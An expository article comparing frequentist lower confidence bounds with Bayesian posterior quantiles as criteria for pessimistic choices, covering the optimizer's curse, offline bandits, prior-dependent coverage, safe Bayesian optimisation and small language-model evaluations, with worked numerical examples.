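# Bayesian posterior quantiles and frequentist lower confidence bounds as criteria for pessimistic decisions

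## Background: two ways to put a lower bound on an uncertain value

A pessimistic decision rule is a way to choose among options whose values are uncertain. The decision maker gives each option a low estimate, a number that the option's value probably exceeds, and picks the option with the highest low estimate. Statistics has two standard ways to compute this estimate. One is the lower confidence bound, from frequentist statistics, in which probability means how often something happens over many repetitions. The other is the posterior quantile, from Bayesian statistics, in which probability means a degree of belief that is revised as data come in.

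The two numbers are usually close when there is plenty of data but can differ greatly when there is little, and they rest on different assumptions even when they agree. A lower confidence bound has to be at or below the true value at a stated rate, whatever that value is. A posterior quantile depends on a prior, which describes what someone believed before seeing the data.

### One choice from a fixed dataset

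A decision-maker must choose one of k options. Option i has an unknown value μ_i, its long-run average reward. The decision-maker has a record of n_i past rewards from each option and will get no further trials. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for a finite list of options. "Offline" is a more common word than "batch" for this setting, and the literature often calls it an offline bandit, after the slot machine. An option can also be a whole policy, a rule that prescribes an action for every situation. Its value is then the average reward the policy brings.

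A decision-maker who overrates an option but can keep experimenting will try it, collect poor rewards and lower the estimate. In the offline problem, the decision-maker acts on the mistaken estimate and has no further trials in which to correct it.

Regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the option chosen, so a decision-maker who takes an option worth 0.7 when the best is worth 0.9 has a regret of 0.2. Since the true values are unknown, an analyst has to decide what to hold fixed when evaluating regret. Xiao and colleagues fix the true values and average the regret over the datasets those values could have produced. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, fix the dataset and let the true values vary over those still possible given the data.

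### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The greedy rule takes the option with the highest average reward on record. Even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average over repeated datasets, the highest of several estimates is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Their simplest example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the highest tends to select an estimate that noise has pushed up. With four options the average overestimate is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

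The effect needs neither normal noise nor tied options. Write m_i for the estimate of option i, s for the option with the highest estimate, and b for the option with the highest true value. Then

m_s − μ_s ≥ m_s − μ_b ≥ m_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because no option's value exceeds μ_b, and the right one holds because no estimate exceeds m_s. Since m_b is unbiased, m_b − μ_b averages zero over repeated datasets. The overestimate of the chosen option, m_s − μ_s, therefore averages zero or more.

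Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with true values spaced Δ apart, but the simulation contained an error. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average overestimate at Δ = 1 from 0.22 to 0.54. At Δ = 2, the greedy rule picks the best option 92 percent of the time, but the estimate for the chosen option is still 0.21 too high on average. Errors that the estimates share also weaken the effect. If the estimates for two equally good options always have the same error, neither option looks better by chance, and the average overestimate vanishes.

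Overestimating an option's value does not always lead to a bad choice. If all three options are worth zero, every choice has zero regret, however disappointed the decision-maker may be. Overestimates cause harm when some options have much less data than others, because the options with the noisiest estimates are then chosen too often. Suppose a clinic has records of 20 patients on treatment A, whose true success rate is 0.8, and two patients on treatment B, whose true success rate is 0.5. There is a one in four chance that both patients on B recover, giving B a perfect record that A matches only about 1 percent of the time. A greedy clinic therefore picks the worse treatment roughly a quarter of the time, with a regret of 0.3 each time.

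### The pessimistic rule

The proposed remedy is to subtract from each average a margin that grows as the data thin out. In the form that Xiao and colleagues analyse, the decision-maker picks the option with the largest

m_i − β/√n_i,

where β is a positive number set in advance. Setting β to zero gives back the greedy rule, and a plus sign in place of the minus gives an optimistic rule, which favours options that nobody has tried much.

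For rewards between 0 and 1 and an allowed error of 5 percent, one standard choice of β, derived below, is 1.22. The margin is then 0.87 for treatment B and 0.27 for treatment A. Even if both of B's patients recover, its low estimate is only 0.13. A's low estimate falls below that only if eight or fewer of its 20 patients recover. At a true recovery rate of 0.8, this happens in about one dataset in ten thousand, so the pessimistic clinic almost never makes the greedy clinic's mistake.

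The pessimistic rule makes a different mistake when the untried treatment is good. If A's true rate is 0.5 and B's is 0.95, the pessimistic rule picks A in about 77 percent of datasets, with a regret of 0.45, whereas the greedy rule picks B in about 94 percent. Which rule has the lower regret depends on the true rates, which the clinic does not know.

This form of pessimism corrects choices only when the data cover some options better than others. If every option has the same number of observations, the margins are equal and the pessimistic rule picks the same option as the greedy rule. In Smith and Winkler's example, the pessimistic rule would change only the value the decision-maker expects to receive.

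### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian low estimate comes from the posterior, which combines a prior with a likelihood. For an option that either succeeds or fails, the value is the success rate p. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown p. For 20 successes in 20 independent trials it is p^20, which is about 0.12 if p is 0.9 and about 0.0008 if p is 0.7. The prior is a probability distribution over p that describes belief before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product so that it sums to 1. If the prior gives p = 0.7 and p = 0.9 a probability of 0.5 each, then after 20 straight successes the posterior probability that p is 0.9 is 99.3 percent.

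Smith and Winkler advise correcting the optimizer's curse without pessimism, by ranking the options by their posterior means. If the prior for each value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is half the raw estimate, so an estimate of 2 becomes 1. If the prior is right, the posterior mean of the chosen option does not overestimate its value on average, because the choice depends only on the data, which the posterior already takes into account. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker has to get the distributions from somewhere.

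A low posterior quantile corrects for noise through the prior, as the posterior mean does, but also penalises the remaining uncertainty. This pessimistic penalty needs its own justification, because the optimizer's curse alone is not a reason for it.

### One inequality, two probabilities

Let D be the data, θ the full truth about the options, and μ the value of one option, which θ determines. Let δ be the error probability the decision-maker allows, such as 0.05.

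A lower confidence bound is a number L(D), computed from the data, such that for every possible truth θ

P( L(D) ≤ μ | θ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a frequentist lower confidence bound, the truth is fixed and the dataset is random. If one collected the data many times under the same truth, the bound would lie at or below the true value in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. The bound's coverage at a given truth is the fraction it actually achieves there, and a valid bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every truth, including the least favourable one. The bound needs no prior, but it still needs assumptions about how the data arise, such as independent trials.

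A posterior quantile is the number q(D) below which the value lies with posterior probability δ. When the posterior is continuous,

P( q(D) ≤ μ | D ) = 1 − δ.

In the Bayesian approach, the dataset is fixed and the true value is random, with the posterior as its distribution. The probability attached to the lower bound applies to the observed dataset, not to datasets that might have been observed instead. It is calculated from the prior and the likelihood, so it is only as reliable as they are.

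In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) use one definition for both bounds. They call an estimate of a policy's return "safe" if it is at or below the true return with probability at least 1 − δ, where a Bayesian conditions that probability on the data and a frequentist conditions it on the truth. Many papers on offline learning call either number a "lower confidence bound", so a reader has to check what the probability is conditioned on. In the Bayesian work that Petrik and colleagues survey, the bound is the posterior mean minus β posterior standard deviations. With a normal posterior, β = 1.645 gives exactly the 5 percent quantile. One published algorithm uses a multiplier that equals 3.87 for a problem with a single unknown parameter, so its bound is far below that quantile.

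The difference in conditioning matters when there are several options. A pessimistic rule computes k bounds and picks the option with the highest, so it favours bounds that are too high by chance, much as the greedy rule favours lucky estimates. A lower confidence bound that is correct 95 percent of the time for each option on its own can be correct less often for the option that wins. The usual correction is to divide δ by k, so that all k bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and Xiao and colleagues include this correction in their margin. With ten options, 20 observations of each and rewards between 0 and 1, the margin widens from 0.27 to 0.36. A posterior quantile needs no such widening, because its probability is already conditional on the data that determine which option wins, but this advantage depends entirely on the prior.

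### Twenty successes in twenty trials

Suppose an option has succeeded in all 20 trials, so its observed success rate is 1, and let δ be 0.05. Four ways of computing a lower bound on the true rate give four different values.

| Method | Lower bound | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.726 | Independent rewards, each between 0 and 1 |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.861 | Independent trials that succeed or fail, with one constant success rate |
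| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 0.867 | The binomial assumptions, and a prior that spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Posterior quantile, Beta(100, 1) prior | 0.975 | The binomial assumptions, and a prior equivalent to 99 earlier successes without a failure |

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Weisstein's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the one-sided form, which implies that the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 0.05, this is the 1.22/√n used for the clinic. With n = 20, the margin is 0.274 and the lower bound is 1 − 0.274 = 0.726.

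This bound is lower than it needs to be for trials that can only succeed or fail. If the true rate were 0.726, a run of 20 successes would have a probability of about 0.17 percent, a thirtieth of the 5 percent that δ allows. The bound is loose because the same formula has to hold for any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, including partial rewards.

The exact binomial bound uses the fact that each trial either succeeds or fails. It is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability δ. No result beats 20 successes in 20 trials, so for δ = 0.05 the bound solves p^20 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861. At any lower success rate, the probability of 20 successes in 20 trials would be below 0.05.

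The coverage of this bound depends on the true rate. If the true rate is 0.9, the bound is never wrong, since even a perfect record gives a bound of only 0.861. If the true rate is 0.85, the bound is wrong only after a perfect record, because 19 successes give a bound of 0.784. The probability of a perfect record is then 3.9 percent, so coverage is 96.1 percent. Coverage is 95 percent at some true rates and higher at others, because the number of successes is a whole number and coverage must be at least 95 percent at every true rate.

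Both posterior quantiles use beta priors, the usual choice for a success rate. A Beta(a, 1) prior has a density proportional to p^(a−1), so a larger a puts more probability near 1. Multiplying by the likelihood p^20 gives a Beta(a + 20, 1) posterior, under which the probability that the rate is below x is x^(a+20). Setting this to 0.05 gives the quantile 0.05^(1/(a+20)). The uniform prior has a = 1, which gives 0.05^(1/21) = 0.867. With a = 100, the quantile is 0.05^(1/120) = 0.975.

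Setting a = 0 in the formula gives 0.05^(1/20), the exact bound. The exact bound and the uniform-prior quantile are close in this example because they differ by only one notional observation. When n trials produce no failures, the Rule of Three gives 3/n as an approximate 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. For 20 trials the limit is 0.15, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.85. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces the rule to the one-sided exact bound and shows that, among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner conform with it. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another popular prior of this kind, but its quantile for 20 successes in 20 trials is 0.910, which is further from the uniform-prior quantile than the exact bound is.

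The Beta(100, 1) prior is informative, with a mean of 0.990 and a 5 percent quantile of 0.970 before the first trial. Twenty successes raise that quantile to 0.975, whereas under the uniform prior they raise it from 0.05 to 0.867. Nearly all of the 0.975 comes from the prior. Relying this heavily on the prior is reasonable if the option is, say, a slightly changed version of a device that has long run without failures, but reckless if the prior is only a hunch.

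*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against defaulting to the most cautious estimate, here the lowest of the four numbers, when an event has never yet occurred. The paper warns that conservative bounds and ignorance priors can give misleading results when used in further calculations, and it recommends an honest prior and the full posterior instead. For example, a planner who takes 0.867 as the success rate would calculate a 0.24 probability that the next ten trials all succeed. Averaging over the whole posterior from the same uniform prior gives 0.68. A low estimate that is useful for ranking options can therefore be a poor forecast of how the chosen option will perform.

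### Where pessimistic rules are used

The largest body of work on these rules is in offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that learns policies from logged actions and rewards. Petrik and colleagues report that most Bayesian work on offline bandits and offline reinforcement learning uses the rule of picking the action with the highest lower bound, a practice they dispute. The frequentist work that inspired this Bayesian work typically gets its bounds from Hoeffding-type inequalities.

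Petrik and Russell name medical care, agriculture and robotics as fields where experiments can be too expensive or too slow, so decisions must rely on a fixed dataset. They compute bounds for whole policies by taking the worst case over an ambiguity set, a set of models that are plausible given the data. Besides helping to choose among candidates, a low bound may lead the people responsible to collect more data or keep their current policy. A health service faces the same kind of problem when it must choose one therapy after a trial has closed.

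Some AI safety researchers have proposed a related rule for AI agents. Before acting, an agent would make a deliberately high estimate of the probability that the action causes harm, and it would not act if the estimate exceeded a threshold. An upper bound on the probability of harm gives a lower bound on the probability of no harm, so the agent's designer faces the same choice between a confidence bound and a posterior quantile.

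## How the prior changes what a posterior quantile guarantees

A posterior quantile may not have the same coverage as a lower confidence bound. Its coverage, meaning how often it lies at or below a fixed true value, depends on where that value falls relative to the prior. With normal data and a normal prior, this coverage has an exact formula.

### Coverage at a fixed truth

Suppose a decision-maker measures an option's value μ once. The measurement x has normal noise with standard deviation s, and the prior for μ is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. The posterior is then also normal, with mean m + w(x − m) and standard deviation √w·s, where

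w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the posterior mean moves from the prior mean towards the measurement. The 5 percent quantile is 1.645 posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean:

q = m + w(x − m) − 1.645·√w·s.

To find its coverage, hold μ fixed and write x as μ + s·z, where z is a standard normal variable. Solving q ≤ μ for z shows that the quantile is at or below the true value with probability

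Φ( [(1 − w)(μ − m) + 1.645·√w·s] / (w·s) ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a.

When τ and s both equal 1, w is ½ and the formula simplifies to Φ(μ − m + 2.326). Coverage is 99 percent if the true value equals the prior mean, 91 percent if it is one prior standard deviation lower, 63 percent if it is two lower, and 25 percent if it is three lower. Coverage falls below 95 percent when the true value is more than 0.68 standard deviations below the prior mean, which has a probability of about one quarter under the prior.

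Coverage is exactly 95 percent when averaged over true values drawn from the prior. The same holds for any prior with a continuous posterior, because a quantile that is right with probability 95 percent given each dataset is also right 95 percent of the time over all the true values and datasets that the prior and likelihood generate. But errors are most frequent for options that are worse than expected, which are the options a pessimistic rule is supposed to avoid.

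In exchange, the prior improves the bound when the prior mean m is close to the truth. If m and the truth are both 0, the quantile averages −1.16 and the lower confidence bound x − 1.645 averages −1.645, so the quantile is closer to the truth on average and more often below it. If m is 0 but the truth is −3, the quantile averages −2.66, which is above the truth, while the confidence bound averages −4.645 and still has 95 percent coverage.

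An overconfident prior can greatly reduce coverage. When the truth is 2 below the prior mean, halving τ to 0.5 lowers coverage from 63 percent to less than 0.001 percent, while raising τ to 3 increases it to 93 percent. But no normal prior, however wide, makes the quantile a valid lower confidence bound, because coverage goes to zero as the truth moves further below the prior mean.

A prior that rules out some values can fail even when the truth is unremarkable. Analysts measuring very small quantities may use a prior that is flat above zero and gives negative values no probability. *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) recounts a finding by Willink that the coverage of the resulting intervals tends to zero as the true quantity does. Lower bounds fail in this way because every posterior quantile is positive, and so too high if the truth is zero. With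 one normal measurement, the lower bound's coverage is 67 percent when the truth is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and about 95 percent when it equals the standard deviation. A health service whose prior rules out harm would therefore always find a positive lower bound on the benefit of a useless treatment.

Some two-sided intervals avoid this problem. A highest-density interval contains the most probable values, so it can start at zero. Unlike a low quantile, it has a guaranteed minimum coverage in a class of problems where the parameter has a lower bound. *On the behavior of Bayesian credible intervals* gives this minimum as (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is about 90 percent for a nominal 95 percent interval.

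### What more data can repair

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the prior's influence fades. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) states it for smooth models with a finite number of parameters and a prior with full support, meaning one that gives every region of possible parameter values positive probability. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate, such as the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. The largest difference between the posterior and normal probabilities of any event goes to zero.

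Over repeated datasets, the estimate varies around the truth with the same variance as the posterior. A point 1.645 posterior standard deviations below the estimate is therefore at or below the truth in about 95 percent of datasets, so that posterior quantile is an approximate lower confidence bound. The argument also assumes that the likelihood is correct, because extra data cannot correct a model that leaves out the true distribution.

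The table applies the coverage formula to the average of n measurements to show how quickly this happens in the normal case. The prior and the noise in each measurement both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Measurements | Coverage, truth at the prior mean | Coverage, truth 2 below | Coverage, truth 3 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 63% | 25% |
| 10 | 96% | 86% | 78% |
| 100 | 95% | 93% | 91% |
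| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 94% |

Away from the prior mean, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in data removes about nine tenths of it. In an offline problem, n is the number of observations of each option, so a clinic with a thousand patients on one treatment and two on another can ignore the prior for the first treatment but depends heavily on it for the second.

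### Models with infinitely many unknowns

The theorem can fail when the unknown is a function, such as a machine's performance at every setting. Dennis Cox showed this in 1993 and David Freedman in 1999. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2014) describes Freedman's setting, an infinite list of unknown numbers, each observed with noise. If the noise variance is 1/n and the prior variances shrink toward zero along the list, then however large n is, infinitely many of the unknowns have a prior variance below 1/n. Their weight w is therefore below ½, and the prior counts for more than the data. In Freedman's example, the total squared error varies on a different scale under the posterior than over repeated datasets, so the natural credible set does not reach its nominal coverage.

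*Frequentist properties of Bayesian inequality tests* (2016) gives a geometric reason. With finitely many parameters, a smooth prior is nearly flat in a small enough neighbourhood of the truth, so it barely affects the posterior once the data have narrowed the possibilities to that neighbourhood. Infinite-dimensional spaces have no counterpart to ordinary volume, so "flat" has no meaning there.

Freedman concluded that anyone who wants frequentist coverage in such a problem has to compute it. His examples still hold, but later work has qualified this conclusion by altering the natural credible set. *Adaptive Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (2014) changes the set's shape to obtain exact coverage in the limit, and *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* enlarges credible sets until they become confidence sets.

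A pessimistic rule needs only one number for each option, its average reward, and this sometimes reduces the prior's effect on coverage. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) derives one-sided credible intervals for species that a sample has missed. One of these intervals is valid in the limit for any choice of the prior's tuning parameters if the true distribution has finite support, though those parameters still affect coverage in finite samples.

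Under a Pitman–Yor prior, which is a prior over entire probability distributions, a low posterior quantile can fail as a lower confidence bound even with a large amount of data. The prior has a parameter σ between 0 and 1. The limit theorem in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) implies that, if rewards are continuous and so never repeat, the posterior for the average reward settles at (1 − σ) times the observed average plus σ times the prior's average. With σ = 0.2, a true average of 0.5 and a prior average of 0.9, it settles at 0.58. The posterior narrows around this wrong number as data accumulate, so the coverage of its low quantile falls to zero. The bias disappears for rewards that take only a few distinct values, such as success and failure.

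### Priors chosen to match confidence bounds

A statistician can also choose the prior so that posterior quantiles have the right coverage. *Objective Priors* (2011) calls such priors quantile matching priors and classifies them by how fast the coverage error shrinks as the sample size n grows. The error is of order 1/n for a first-order matching prior and 1/n^(3/2) for a second-order one. With the normal prior in the table above, the error shrinks more slowly, at order 1/√n.

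For a normal mean with known noise, a flat prior makes the posterior quantile x − 1.645·s, which is exactly the lower confidence bound. This prior corresponds to w = 1 in the coverage formula, which then gives 95 percent coverage whatever the true mean is. The same approach works approximately in other one-parameter models if the statistician transforms the parameter so that its estimate has nearly the same variance everywhere, puts a flat prior on the transformed parameter, and converts back. For a success rate p, the transformation is the arcsine of √p, which gives a prior density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the Jeffreys prior, which has been the standard first-order matching prior for a single parameter since the work of Welch and Peers in the 1960s.

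*Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that this result needs care with discrete data. In the example of 20 successes in 20 trials, the Jeffreys quantile is 0.910. If the true rate is 0.9, such a perfect record occurs 12 percent of the time and puts the quantile above the true rate, so coverage is 88 percent instead of 95. The uniform-prior quantile never exceeds 0.867, so its coverage at this rate is 100 percent, even though the uniform prior is not the matching one.

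Most practical models also have nuisance parameters, unknowns that affect the data but are not of interest. The matching condition then leaves part of the prior undetermined. *Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic* (2015) explains that, in a suitable parametrisation, one can multiply the Jeffreys prior for the parameter of interest by any function of the nuisance parameters and still match to first order. Second-order matching adds an equation that helps to choose among these priors. *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* (2008) proves that exact matching is possible for several quantities in a model of two correlated normal variables.

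A matching prior is chosen for one quantity in one sampling model, so it does not express anyone's beliefs about the option. A decision-maker who uses it can safely read the posterior quantile as a confidence bound, but loses the benefit of real prior knowledge. Someone with good reason to expect a value near zero would get a lower bound of −1.645 on average, instead of the −1.16 that an informative prior gave.

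### Gaussian-process bounds in safe optimisation

In safe Bayesian optimisation, a lower bound that is too high can lead to broken equipment. For example, an engineer tuning a robot's controller may want never to try a setting whose performance is below a safety threshold. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for this task, starts from a few settings known to be safe and expands to others whose lower bound on performance meets the threshold.

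The bounds come from a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel function sets how strongly values at different inputs are correlated. After some trials, each setting has a posterior mean and standard deviation, and the lower bound is the mean minus β standard deviations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains why the ordinary posterior quantile is inadequate here. The quantile concerns one setting at one time, but the algorithm needs bounds that hold for all settings throughout the search. The quantile also treats the performance function as random, although the actual machine has a fixed one.

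Theorists have derived multipliers that do give a frequentist guarantee. For an assumed noise variance λ of at most 1, one of those that Fiedler and colleagues discuss is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

R limits the size of the noise, and K is the matrix of prior covariances between the settings tried so far. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the kernel. With δ = 0.05 and R² = λ, the second term is 2.45 before the first trial and grows after that. According to Fiedler and colleagues, all earlier implementations they knew of used a heuristic instead, usually setting β to 2. A multiplier of 2 would give a 2.3 percent quantile at a single setting if the prior were correct, but none of the theoretical safety guarantees apply to it.

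The theory gives a sufficient condition, so a multiplier below the theoretical one need not fail in practice, but simulations show that it can. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that on synthetic functions the heuristic led to significant violations of the bounds, even in fairly benign settings. Using the theoretical multiplier with too small a value of B also led to significant safety violations. Using the valid multiplier therefore shifts the difficulty from choosing the prior to choosing B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that the algorithm is overcautious if the guess is too high and unsafe if it is too low, and proposes estimating the norm from data.

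The frequentist and Bayesian guarantees share a formula, but the Bayesian prior gives probability zero to all the functions that the frequentist guarantee covers. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that under the frequentist guarantee an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm is at most B. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* that a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability 1.

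Fiedler and colleagues respond by removing the Gaussian process from the safety bound. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings and a limit E on the measurement error. If a setting at distance d from a new one has a measured performance of y, the new setting's performance is at least y − E − L·d. With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and d = 0.2, the lower bound is 0.5. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad prior can slow the search without making it unsafe. An engineer can often get L from physics or a detailed simulation, but the guarantee fails if L or E is wrong.

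### A confidence band built from a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas keep the Gaussian-process prior but construct the confidence band differently. They divide each candidate function's prior density by its posterior density. At the true function, this ratio starts at 1 and is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current one. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The band consists of all functions whose ratio is below 20, so it contains the true function at every step of the search with probability at least 95 percent. This guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, provided the noise model is correct.

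This protection makes the lower bound more conservative. In the example of a single normal measurement, if the prior has mean 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the lower end of the band is x − √(6.68 + x²/2), which falls further below x as x moves away from the prior mean.

| Measurement | Posterior quantile | Lower confidence bound | Prior-to-posterior band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
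| −3 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −6.3 |

A surprising measurement widens the band but leaves the width of the posterior unchanged. The band's lower edge is below the ordinary confidence bound, partly because the band is two-sided and holds at all times. The ordinary bound is usually preferable for a single unknown number, and the band is worth using when the unknown is a function.

In their main simulation, Neiswanger and Ramdas drew a function from one Gaussian process and analysed it with another that assumed much smoother functions. The usual 95 percent posterior band was narrow and wrong after three observations, and more observations did not correct it. Their own band was very wide at first, then narrowed around the true function. The simulation used only one function, so it gives no coverage rate. They also searched for the minimum of the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test problem,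 with a wrong prior, 50 steps and 10 random seeds. The search approached the minimum faster with their band than with the posterior band. In a one-dimensional test with a correct prior, the search using the posterior band found the minimum sooner.

The simulations used a slightly altered ratio to keep the computation stable. This amounts to putting some trust in the prior, so the plotted bands do not carry the full guarantee. When the true noise was much larger than the model assumed, the paper's band also missed the true function until the likelihood was raised to the power 0.75 to weaken its influence.

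### Small evaluations of language models

Some evidence supports Bayesian intervals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared methods for putting error bars on a language model's accuracy when a test has few questions. The usual method takes the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed.

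This method fails when a model answers every question correctly, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. A pessimistic rule that uses the interval's lower bound would therefore prefer an option with two successes in two trials to one with 99 in 100, the mistake pessimism is meant to prevent.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 datasets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Nominal 95 percent CLT intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time at 100 questions. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to their nominal coverage at every size, as did Wilson intervals, a frequentist method designed for proportions. When questions came in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, only intervals from a Bayesian model of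 the grouping had the right coverage at every size.

However, the main comparison favours the Bayesian intervals because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, which guarantees 95 percent coverage when averaged over the prior. In additional, more informative tests, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from distributions concentrated near 0.17, 0.5 or 0.83. They also fixed the accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 simulated datasets for each value. The Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly with more data. Their coverage was generally no worse than that of the CLT intervals.

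These results support using a broad prior rather than a crude approximation when samples are small. They do not include tests of a confident but wrong prior, which gave 25 percent coverage or less in the normal example. They also concern two-sided intervals, which can have the right overall coverage even when the true value falls below them more often than above them.

### Penalties from a working posterior

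In offline reinforcement learning, the posterior is often only an approximation. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, estimates each action's Q-value, the total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and then behaves optimally. The method scores each action by the posterior mean of its Q-value minus α posterior standard deviations and picks the action with the highest score.

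The logged data do not contain Q-values, so the algorithm constructs a target for each step by adding the recorded reward to its current estimate of the next state's value. It then fits a Gaussian process to these targets and repeats the process. The targets therefore contain errors from the previous round's estimates. They are generally neither normal nor independent, although the Gaussian-process formula assumes both. The noise variances are chosen to stabilise the fit. For these reasons, Guo calls the result a "working posterior".

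The 95 percent average from the start of this section assumes that the data come from the stated likelihood, so it does not apply here, even to someone who fully accepts the prior. Setting α to 1.645 would not make the score a 5 percent quantile of anyone's considered beliefs. Guo therefore treats the score as a decision rule and writes that reading it as a lower confidence bound "requires additional calibration conditions".

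## What each guarantee says once the data are known

When a lower confidence bound has exactly 95 percent coverage, that figure is an average over all the datasets that a given truth could produce. For the dataset a decision-maker actually has, the bound can be certain to be right or fairly likely to be wrong. A decision-maker who relies on the average ignores useful evidence if the observed dataset is visibly more or less informative than usual, which is a standard Bayesian objection to confidence guarantees. Critics of Bayesian methods answer that a posterior can give the same false claim a high probability in almost every dataset.

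### The lost submarine

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the Bayesian objection with an old example. A 10-metre submersible has lost contact, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch in the middle of its hull. Two air bubbles rise from the hull, each equally likely to come from any point along it. Each bubble must surface within 5 metres of the hatch, so if the bubbles are d metres apart with midpoint x, the hatch must lie within 5 − d/2 metres of x.

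Four statisticians on board each propose an interval with 50 percent coverage. The last two columns of the table give the coverage among datasets in which the bubbles are the same distance apart.

| Method | Interval | Coverage, bubbles 9 m apart | Coverage, bubbles 0.5 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling distribution of the midpoint | x ± 1.46 | 100% | 31% |
| Span between the bubbles | x ± d/2 | 100% | 5% |
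| Most powerful interval | x ± d/2 if d is below 5, otherwise x ± (5 − d/2) | 100% | 5% |
| Posterior interval, flat prior | x ± (5 − d/2)/2 | 50% | 50% |

The span between the bubbles has 50 percent coverage because each bubble is equally likely to surface on either side of the hatch, so half of all pairs surround it. But if the bubbles surface at 0.5 and 9.5 metres, the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5, and the span is certain to contain it. If they surface at 1 and 1.5 metres, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6, and the span covers only about 5 percent of that range.

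The width of the interval can also mislead. When the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5, the most powerful method gives the interval from 1 to 1.5, which probably misses the hatch. It gives the same interval when the bubbles are at −3.5 and 6, and then the interval must contain the hatch. This method still ranks highest of the four in frequentist theory, because it excludes false positions most often on average. By the same standard, the posterior interval is worse than the fixed-width interval in the first row.

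### Relevant subsets

The datasets with bubbles half a metre apart form a relevant subset, a recognisable group of datasets in which coverage differs from its nominal level. Ronald Fisher argued that inference should take such groups into account. Robert Buehler and others later found them in common methods, including Student's t interval for a normal mean with unknown variance, where wide intervals contain the true mean more often than narrow ones.

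*Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* gives an example in which ten observations have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so the 95 percent t interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4. A reliable informant then reveals that the true standard deviation is 0.15. The long-run coverage of t intervals is still 95 percent, but with a flat prior on the true mean, the posterior probability that this interval contains the true mean is 99.8 percent.

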